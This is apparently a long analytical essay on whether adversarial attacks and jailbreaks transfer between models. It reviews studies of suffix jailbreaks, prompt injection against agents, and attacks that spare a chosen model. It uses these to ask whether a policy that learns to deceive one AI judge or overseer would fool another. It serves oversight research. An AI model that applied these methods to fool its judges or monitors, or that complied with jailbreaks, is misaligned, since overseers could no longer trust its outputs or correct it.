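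That reply is fair, but it narrows the theory. Some attacks exploit patterns that many models learn from the data, while others exploit quirks of a single model. We can't tell which kind an attack is from its success on the source model alone. Similarly, a policy trained to satisfy one judge may have found a weakness that no other judge has.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later objected that non-robust features aren't useful in general. Ilyas and his co-authors had trained their networks on labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried three ways of training without labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They made one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, trained networks on each set in all four ways, and compared each network's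 accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy with every training method, while those trained on non-robust features kept as little as 31%.

Li and his co-authors described non-robust features as shortcuts that work within one way of training. Consistent with this, adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

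This is a stronger objection to calling the features "real" than to the explanation of transfer. If networks trained in different ways rely on different fragile patterns, attacks on one should work poorly on another, and they did. But it limits how far the early experiments generalize, because they mostly compared classifiers trained on labelled pictures. It also means that two models with different designs may share more weaknesses than their designs suggest.

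Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggested in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of larger meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. To test this, they trained a classifier on pictures with seemingly wrong labels, so that it would learn only non-robust features, and tested it on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, it should have done no better than chance, which is about 11% with nine categories. It got between 24% and 31% right. In a stricter version, where visible features pointed to the wrong label, it still got 22% to 24%. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the stricter version gave 11% to 14% against a chance level of 10%.

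Springer and his co-authors also found that attack-resistant classifiers make better source models than ordinary ones. This fits their view, because an attack on such a classifier has to disturb larger and more meaningful patterns, which other classifiers are also likely to use.

### Attacks that spare a chosen model

Transfer isn't inevitable even between similar models. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early survey, mentions a counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues that suggested transfer might not be an inherent property of neural networks. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (2020), Wang, Zhang and colleagues made attacks that fool some models but not others. They say a maker of self-driving cars could, for example, use such attacks to sabotage a rival's cars without affecting its own.

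One attack method raises the loss of the models it targets while holding down the loss of the models it spares. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary attack on ResNet-50 also fooled a second network, VGG16, 50.28% of the time. Adding VGG16 to the calculation as a model to spare reduced that rate to 0.58%, while the attack still fooled ResNet-50 99.63% of the time.

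The linear example shows why an attack can leave one model's score unchanged and lose little of its effect on the other. An attacker who knows both sets of weights can lower x1 by 0.4 and raise x2 by 0.3, a change that still has length 0.5. A's score falls by 0.8, compared with the maximum of 1.0. B's score doesn't change, since −0.4 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0. The attack still uses the shared feature, x1, but the change to x2, which only B uses, cancels the effect on B.

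An attacker needs information about B to do this. When Wang and his co-authors didn't have VGG16's parameters, they trained a stand-in with the same design and tried to spare that. On ImageNet, the resulting attack fooled the real VGG16 26.34% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they used stand-ins that were only related to VGG16. An ordinary attack fooled VGG16 74.78% of the time. Trying to spare one stand-in reduced this to 41.82% or 30.74%, depending on the stand-in, and trying to spare both reduced it to 20.03%. As with attacks on several source models, optimizing against more models made the result carry over better to a related one.

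These experiments show that shared features make transfer possible but don't guarantee it. They are weaker evidence about what happens when nobody is trying to prevent transfer. A policy rewarded only by judge A isn't trained to avoid fooling judge B, so the ordinary attacks are a closer comparison.

### Features packed together

Explanations from 2025 and 2026 focus on how networks store features. Researchers often treat a feature inside a network as a direction in a space that has one dimension for each of a layer's internal numbers. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. Its cost is interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it:

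reading of a feature = its own activity + the sum of (activity × overlap) over all other features

Suppose the "cat" feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 20 unrelated features. An ordinary picture might fully activate one of them, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all 20 at a strength of 0.3 adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the network registers a cat even though the picture contains nothing like one.

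Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. Results from a real image classifier were consistent with this, though Gorton and Lewis could measure its superposition only indirectly. They also reinterpreted the experiment with the seemingly wrong labels. In their view, the altered pictures can teach a network about cats because they activate overlapping combinations of features that are each useful.

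Superposition explains why a single network is vulnerable. It doesn't predict transfer by itself, because two networks could pack the same features differently and so have different weaknesses. Gorton and Lewis did not run a transfer experiment.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) proposes that the training data determine how a network packs its features. Features that often occur together interfere most, so training tends to arrange them to keep that interference low. If these co-occurrence patterns are strong enough, separately trained networks end up with nearly the same arrangement and therefore the same weaknesses. One network's arrangement may be a rotated copy of another's, but rotation doesn't change how much the features overlap, so the same changes to the input fool both networks.

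They tested this on an artificial task in which a network had to pick the class with the most evidence in its input. They varied only how the evidence for different classes occurred together:

| Pattern in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class occurs independently | 5% |
| Classes come in pairs whose evidence occurs together | 33% |
| One overall pattern links all the classes | 98% |

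When the network had as many dimensions as classes, superposition was unnecessary, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

Stevinson and his co-authors then looked at image classifiers. In a classifier with only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten categories, the overlaps between categories had a correlation of 0.89 with how an attack aimed at one category affected the others. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Classifiers trained from different random starting points had similar overlaps, so their theory implies that attacks should transfer between them, but they measured transfer only on the artificial task. They also say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

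### Which explanations predict transfer

The explanations are partly compatible, since two networks that rely on the same fragile patterns, or pack their features in the same way, will tend to have aligned gradients. But the explanations predict transfer under different conditions, and researchers have tested some of them more directly than others.

| Explanation | Predicts transfer when | Test of transfer |
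|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a linear classifier (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Both models behave like the linear classifier for the same data | Handwritten digits |
| Gradient alignment (Demontis and colleagues) | The gradients point in similar directions and the target is sensitive | Digits, malware and faces |
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Both models learned the same fragile patterns | Five network designs |
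| Shortcuts (Li and colleagues) | Both models learned in the same way | Four ways of training |
| Superposition alone (Gorton and Lewis) | No prediction without a similar arrangement of features | None |
| Similar arrangement of features (Stevinson and colleagues) | The data force both models into the same arrangement | Artificial task only |

The 5% result is a problem for premise 2 as it stands. Those networks did the same task using the same evidence, so in an ordinary sense they shared their features, yet attacks on one rarely worked on another. The networks were tiny, and image classifiers may behave differently, but the linear example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose A's weights are (1.2, 1.6) and B's are (1.2, −1.6). Both classifiers use x1 and x2, and their weights differ only in the sign on x2. The best attack on A lowers x1 by 0.3 and x2 by 0.4. This lowers A's score by 1.0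 but raises B's by 0.28, so B becomes more confident in the right answer.

Premise 2 is therefore more plausible as the claim that attacks transfer when models both share features and use them in similar ways. The narrow reading of premise 3 already includes this condition for judges. If one judge treats a long answer as careful and another treats it as padded, a policy that learns to write long answers for the first will probably do worse with the second.

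## When a jailbreak carries over to another language model

Most AI judges are language models, so attacks on language models are a closer match to deceiving an overseer than attacks on image classifiers. Researchers have studied transfer between language models mainly with jailbreaks.

### Suffixes that worked on commercial systems

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that can make a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They optimized a suffix on many requests and several small open models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) at once. Then they tried the suffixes on commercial systems whose parameters they couldn't see. The success rate was as high as 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only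 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

Zou and his co-authors suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna, their main source model, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If they were right, their most famous figure doesn't quite measure transfer in the strict sense, since the source model had been trained on outputs from a model closely related to the target.

In 2024 Nicholas Meade and two colleagues disputed that such suffixes are universal, finding that transfer among open models was often poor and inconsistent. Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University, said in a talk that the suffixes no longer work well on most models, which recognize them and refuse. The 84% therefore describes the models of 2023. Later research has tried to explain why the suffixes worked on systems that nobody had optimized them against.

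### Do similar models break on the same prompts?

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and two colleagues tested the idea that a jailbreak transfers when two models represent text in similar ways. A representation is the list of internal numbers that a model computes from its input. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a language model judged the answers. The 20 models form 380 pairs of source and target, counting each direction separately. The strategies came from an existing collection, so "source" here means a model on which the prompt works.

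To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each prompt. For each prompt, they then listed the prompts with the most similar activity in each model and checked how much the two lists overlapped. If each list has ten prompts and the two share four on average, the similarity is 0.4. Because the lists contain prompts rather than internal numbers, this method can compare models of different sizes.

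Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer when the two models had similar representations and when the prompt worked reliably on the source model. Angell called the correlation with similarity "loose", though it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so similar representations can't be the only reason for transfer. For example, a target that complies with almost anything will share jailbreaks with every source.

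The type of jailbreak also mattered. Prompts that appeal to a model in ordinary language, for example by citing authority or an educational purpose, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of the request. Angell and his co-authors think that natural-language attacks exploit something many models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. Angell said in his talk that some ciphers may also have failed because the model didn't understand the disguised request well enough to give a useful answer.

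### Making two models more alike

The correlation could have other explanations. Similar models often come from the same developer and may share training text and safety training, any of which could give them the same weaknesses.

The three researchers deliberately made three pairs of models more similar through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. The teacher answered only harmless instructions, and the student also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests so that the extra training wouldn't weaken its safeguards. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked on the teacher more often than before, whether they came from the existing collection or from a new search on the student.

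This is causal evidence because the experiment compared each teacher-student pair before and after the student learned from the teacher's harmless answers. The teacher, the student's model family and the student's original training text all stayed the same. The student never saw how the teacher responds to harmful requests, so it couldn't have copied a particular gap in the teacher's refusals. Learning from harmless answers was enough to make the same prompts more likely to work on both models.

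It is less clear that similar representations caused the rise in transfer. A student also picks up its teacher's phrasing and habits, which could also explain it. The timing doesn't fit neatly either, because similarity jumped early and levelled off well before the end of training, while transfer kept rising. Angell and his co-authors suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. That may be right. A sharper test would be to distil the student from an unrelated third model and check that transfer to the original teacher doesn't rise.

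A student that has learned from the target's answers is also not strictly a source model. The experiment is good evidence of what causes transfer, but weak evidence of how often an attack works on a model that wasn't used to create it. It does suggest that a judge trained on another judge's ordinary answers would be less independent than it looks.

At Angell's talk, a listener objected to measuring similarity on harmless prompts. The listener said that a model's representations will be almost the same before and after it learns to refuse, but its refusals will be completely different. Angell replied that harmless prompts are the weaker measure, so a correlation found with them is a stronger result. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't remove the counterexample, because two models can represent a request in the same way and still connect that representation to different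 behaviour. Attacks on image classifiers could likewise fail to transfer when two classifiers shared their features but used them differently.

### Within a family and across families

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found that attacks worked much less often when carried over to a model from a different family. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Unlike a jailbreak, the attack may make the agent do something ordinary, like sending a message, but for the wrong person. The agents worked in simulated email, banking, travel and chat systems, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the planted action.

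Hofer and his co-authors used Qwen3-4B as the source model to optimize strings of text to place around the planted instruction. They optimized some strings for a single task and others for many tasks at once. They kept the attacks that worked on the source model at least once and tried them on seven other models.

| Target model | Optimized for one task | Optimized for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
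| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Model family may not explain why the attacks didn't carry over from Qwen, because every target outside the Qwen family was also a commercial model, and at least one was very hard to attack by any means. When Hofer and colleagues searched for attacks directly on GPT-5, their best methods averaged under 5% success across a larger set of tasks. We therefore can't tell from this test whether GPT-5 lacks Qwen's weakness or shares it but has a margin too wide for these attacks to overcome.

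*JailBound* (2026), from November, helps to separate the effect of model family from that of stronger defenses because it includes open models from another family. Prompts found by a search on Qwen2.5-14B worked on Meta's Llama models between 24% and 50% of the time, and on other Qwen2.5 models between 36% and 57%. These ranges overlap a good deal, and the smallest Llama was easier to break than the smallest Qwen. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI again had the lowest rates, with Gemini in between. The two studies used different attacks, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, part of the apparent barrier between families in the first study is probably due to differences in how well the models were defended.

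Both studies also give some reason to think that an attack can fit its source model too closely. In the table above, the strings optimized for many tasks did worse on the source than the specialized ones, but better on all three larger Qwen models and on Gemini. *JailBound* compares two ways of choosing prompts and suggests that the ones pushed hardest against the source model may have overfitted to it. They transferred less well to every open model listed, by as much as 21 percentage points. This is somewhat at odds with Angell's finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better. Perhaps strength helps transfer only when it comes from something general rather than from details of one model. A policy that trains on thousands of questions is more like the strings optimized for many tasks, which is concerning because those strings transferred better.

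Transfer is easier to predict between closely related models. Developers often fine-tune a model, or briefly train it further for a new purpose. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the original model's representations of a jailbreak prompt can predict whether the prompt will work on a fine-tuned descendant. For descendants of Llama 2, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more, even for a descendant not used to train the predictor.

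### Strict sources and lenient targets

Similarity, like the alignment of gradients, can't explain why transfer is stronger in one direction than in the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen than suffixes optimized on Qwen did to Llama.

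They examined what the suffixes did inside four small models, making 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. In each model they calculated what they call the refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, much as Zhao and colleagues calculated the harmfulness direction. The "push" of a suffix is how far it moves the model's activity back along that direction:

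push = activity along the refusal direction without the suffix − the same with the suffix

Push was the most consistent predictor of whether a suffix made for one request would also work on another. When push was considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. This would raise a 10% chance of success to between about 29% and 80%. How similar the two requests were in meaning mattered much less. Push also predicted success when suffixes went from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama to show a pattern.

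To go beyond correlation, Ball and colleagues rephrased requests to move them forward or back along the refusal direction. Requests further along it were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

The asymmetry plausibly arises because a suffix needs a strong effect to work on a strict model, and that effect is more than enough for a lenient one. The attack-resistant digit classifier fits the same pattern. If judges behave this way, a developer should worry more about a policy that has learned to get wrong answers past a demanding judge than about one that has learned to satisfy an easy judge.

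These results don't settle whether the model is deceived. The refusal direction may also reflect the model's judgement of harm, so a suffix with a large push might make the model see less harm in the request or only make it less inclined to refuse. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) supports the first possibility. It reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably lower a model's perception of harm, and that a correction derived from one type of jailbreak also weakens very different types. If many jailbreaks work by making harmful requests seem harmless, their transfer is better evidence about deception. But Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that left the model's judgement of harm largely intact, so no single mechanism explains every jailbreak.

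### Same training, different jailbreaks

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) examined how much two models share when their training is as similar as possible. Language models first learn from a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining, and only later learn to refuse. For each of 25 collections of pretraining text, the researchers used three models from separate pretraining runs, which differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, to make 150 models of a billion parameters each.

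All 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections, 20 times each. Of these, 1,212 put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 jailbreak templates written by people. Chang and his co-authors recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then compared these rates between pairs of models. The second column below gives the correlation, corrected for random variation in the answers. The third column shows how well the most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked on the other. The last column covers prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model and gives the share that also did so on the other.

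| What the two models share | Correlation | Success of the best prompts, relative to the first model | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Only the safety training | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Changing the run causes most of the drop, and changing the text as well adds little. Even repeating a run from the same starting point, with the text in the same order, gave a correlation of only 0.844. Tiny differences in how computer chips calculate were apparently enough to make the models diverge. Each run was so distinctive that the other model from the same run could always be picked out of all 75 candidates by a model's list of failures.

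This fits poorly with a simple version of premise 2, in which models learn the same features because they learn from the same data. Two models can share the same training text, design and safety training and still differ noticeably in which jailbreaks work on them. The training text mattered more for how many jailbreaks worked, accounting for about half of the variation in the models' average failure rates.

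The third column, in contrast to the second, shows that the best prompts for one model worked 93% as often on a model from a separate run. Separate runs seem to change the ranking of jailbreaks more than they protect against the strong ones. The best template on one model was still the best on a separate run only 27% of the time, but a template can lose first place and remain very effective. For oversight, effectiveness matters more than rank, because training rewards whatever works most reliably on the judge, and in this experiment the most reliable attacks carried over well.

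Part of this transfer may come from the safety training, because all 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on one collection of text with different safety examples, and separate runs differed by about as much as before. The differences between runs therefore don't depend on one set of safety examples, but this doesn't show how much two models would share if their safety training differed. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, putting the average failure rate at 53% when a check by hand suggested 28%. In a smaller comparison using the authors' own labels, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from separate runs. All the models in the experiment were far smaller than commercial ones.

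### Attacks on the input and attacks on the representation

Text jailbreaks sometimes transfer, but early attempts to transfer jailbreaks hidden in images failed almost completely. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a proof about two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently internally.

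Each network works in two steps. It turns the input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and then multiplies those numbers by weights w and adds them up:

output = w · φ(x)

Suppose the first network computes two internal numbers and outputs twice the first number. The second network computes the same two numbers but stores them in the opposite order, so it outputs twice the second number. If an input produces (1, 3) inside the first network, it produces (3, 1) inside the second, and both networks output 2.

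Now an attacker alters the input so that the first network's internal values are (−1, 3) and its output is −2. Given the same altered input, the second network has internal values (3, −1) and also outputs −2. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly between these two networks because they give the same output for every input.

Next the attacker leaves the input unchanged and subtracts 2 from the first network's first internal number. The first network again has (−1, 3) and returns −2. The same subtraction in the second network gives (1, 1), but that network still returns 2 because its first internal number represents something different.

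Real networks have thousands of internal numbers, and two networks may differ by more than their order. Gupta and his co-authors' proof therefore lets the second network's representation be a random rotation of the first's (or a reflection, as in the example). The share of the effect that survives is then the cosine of the angle between the direction the attacker chose and a random direction. In a space with H dimensions its average size is about

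√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, this comes to 0.012, or about 1.2% of the effect. Half the time, this small effect makes the second network slightly more resistant. The chance that as much as 10% of the effect survives, in either direction, is less than three in a billion. The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor attack on a photograph.

The first half of the proof makes a strong assumption, that two networks give the same output for every input. Such networks obviously share every attack on the input. Real models agree mostly on ordinary inputs, but attackers look for unusual ones, where the models may well disagree. The models that Chang and his co-authors trained are an example. The proof shows that an attack on the input can transfer between models with different representations, but not how often it will.

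Experiments support the second half. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels fooled new classifiers almost as often as the ones they were optimized against, while changes to an internal layer seldom transferred. Changes to the first layer transferred somewhat better, perhaps because the classifiers' representations hadn't diverged much by then. For language models, they optimized internal vectors and placed them before those the model computes from the text. These attacks often jailbroke the model they were optimized on but almost never worked on another developer's model, even one with the same number of dimensions.

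They then fine-tuned a single Llama model on three sets of examples and kept 13 versions. Attacks on the internal representations regularly transferred between these versions. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

This helps explain the results of Angell's experiment. Rotating a representation doesn't change which prompts are closest together, so the two networks in the proof would have a similarity of 1 by the nearest-neighbour measure. They would share every text jailbreak but almost no attacks on their internal numbers. An attack on the input transfers if the two models organize text in the same way, but an attack on the internal numbers also requires them to use the same coordinates, which in practice mostly means that one model is derived from the other.

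Some researchers think that models grow more alike inside as they get larger, because they all learn from roughly the same world. If so, attacks could transfer more easily, possibly even those on a model's internal numbers. Better safeguards may be hiding this effect in commercial models, so the low transfer rates there don't refute the idea.

### Why image jailbreaks failed

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a 2024 study of more than 40 open models by Schaeffer and others, is the largest test of whether pictures can carry a jailbreak from one such model to another. The optimized pictures jailbroke the models they were made for but, with two exceptions, had little or no effect on others. Transfer was no better when the two models shared an image-reading part or a language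 model, and optimizing a picture against several models at once didn't help.

In many vision-language models, one part reads the picture and another, the adapter, converts the result into internal numbers that enter a language model alongside those for the text. Gupta and his co-authors therefore argue that giving the language model a picture is more like changing its internal numbers directly than like giving it a sentence. Each developer trains a new adapter, which learns its own way of converting pictures. The researchers found that no two of the models they compared had similar representations of the same pictures just after the adapter. Attacks did transfer when they skipped the adapter and optimized the internal numbers directly against the language model. When they attacked 16 vision-language models with text alone, success on new models ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that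 it was higher when the source and target used the same language model.

This is a good account of where the transfer breaks down, though the proof doesn't quite cover it. Pictures are inputs too, so if two vision-language models gave the same output for every picture, an image jailbreak would transfer between them however their adapters worked. Since the pictures didn't transfer, the models must respond differently to altered pictures, and their mismatched adapters are a likely reason.

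*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that transfer between models, including to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences between models' representations therefore made transfer hard for the methods of 2024 but didn't rule it out.

### What the new overseer reads

A policy can influence a judge only through the judge's input, not by changing its internal numbers, so deceiving a judge is always an input attack, the kind that transfers more easily. The analogy with jailbreaks fits best when two judges read the same written answer, just as two language models can be given the same prompt. If deception transfers as jailbreaks do, a developer should expect partial transfer, with more between closely related judges and less to a judge that is hard to fool. The jailbreak results don't settle whether the same phrases fool different judges, because accepting a bad answer isn't the same as complying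 with a harmful request.

The analogy fits less well when the new overseer uses other evidence. Suppose a policy writes faulty code and has learned to describe it in a way that reassures judge A, which reads only the description. Judge B ignores the description and runs the code. In terms of the two linear classifiers, the description is x1, and B gives it no weight, so making the description more reassuring doesn't change B's score. If B reads the description and also sees the test results, the description still has some influence, and it may determine B's verdict when the tests are inconclusive.

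The important factor is the evidence that reaches the overseer, not the kind of overseer. A person who could run the code but reads only the policy's summary of the test results has much the same input as a judge that reads the summary.

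## Whether overseers share the same blind spots

Two judges that read the same answer may react to it differently. Premise 3 is that overseers share features, meaning only that they treat the same patterns as signs of a right answer, even in wrong answers. Outsiders can't inspect the features of a commercial model, so most of the evidence comes from comparing judges' mistakes. If two judges rely on the same misleading patterns, they should tend to be wrong about the same things.

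### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two models agree makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time. Two unrelated models with an accuracy of 50% match only 50% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a standard formula:

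similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. The maximum is 1. Goel and his co-authors also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For multiple-choice questions with n options, chance agreement is then about

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

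where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. If both models get 60% right on questions with ten options, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9 = 0.378. If they actually choose the same option 60% of the time, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.378) / 0.622, or about 0.36. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near-tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

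Goel and his co-authors sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine judge models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower than Llama on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). These results are correlations, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

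### Developers and shared mistakes

Judges built on models from different companies may not be independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 open models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

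Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors. In the larger collection, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6. In the smaller one, which included many commercial models, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Kim and colleagues estimate that agreement is 13.5 points higher for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy than for two average models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

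However, judges can make the same mistakes because they lack the same knowledge, while premise 3 is about shared features. Kim and his co-authors simulated judges that grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, however the answer is presented. A policy could exploit this by learning to give common wrong answers, which would also get past a second judge with the same gap in its knowledge. That would be a form of transfer, but we would learn little from it about whether a confident tone or a neat layout makes both judges more likely to accept an answer.

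*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical among people.

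This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for each question, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99. The figures for people also come from earlier research rather than from these 568 questions.

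### Panels of judges

Two studies from 2026 measured the errors of language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

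number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The most closely correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Having the judges reason in writing before they answered raised the average correlation to 0.456.

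Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to four to six independent judges on tasks like this. To get this estimate, Kohli draws each person's label independently from the pool of labels for an item, which builds in some of the independence the estimate is meant to measure.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges, which had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose two judges each err on 8% of comparisons. If their errors are unrelated, then when one errs, the other has an 8% chance of erring too. With a correlation of 0.56, that chance rises to about 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92).

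Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and a panel that mixed both kinds did slightly worse by majority vote than a panel of just the three leading models from different companies.

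A smaller study provides contrary evidence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 questions. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models deviated in similar ways. The correlation between strong models may therefore depend on the task. Still, most of this evidence suggests that a second capable judge is a less independent check than it appears, even when it comes from a different developer.

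### Average cases and worst cases

All of these correlations were measured on ordinary material that nobody had optimized to fool a judge. Training makes a policy produce more of whatever its judge accepts, so a rare flaw that the judge misses can spread to nearly every answer. Two judges may therefore agree closely on ordinary answers and still differ on the answers a policy learns to give in training.

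Suppose 10 of 1,000 wrong answers end with an odd phrase. Judge A accepts all 10, along with 70 of the other 990. Those 70 have nothing in common that a policy could learn to reproduce. Judge B also accepts 70 of the 990 answers without the phrase. The table compares two possibilities for B.

| | B accepts the same plain answers but not the phrase | B accepts mostly different plain answers but also the phrase |
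|---|---|---|
| Plain answers that both judges accept | 70 | 5 |
| Answers with the phrase that both judges accept | 0 | 10 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| B's false-positive rate after training adds the phrase to every wrong answer | 0% | 100% |

The judges in the first column look almost identical, but the deception doesn't transfer. It transfers completely in the second column, where the judges look nearly unrelated. Real judges are unlikely to be so extreme, but the average correlation could still lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate how well deception transfers. Hossain and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the panel's majority verdict becomes less reliable.

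Reward models can share some flaws but not others. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that gave similar scores to ordinary answers. After training optimized a policy against one of them, their scores could differ greatly, and raising the score from one reward model didn't raise the score from another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when they came from separate pretraining runs, but some flaws remained because every reward model had them.

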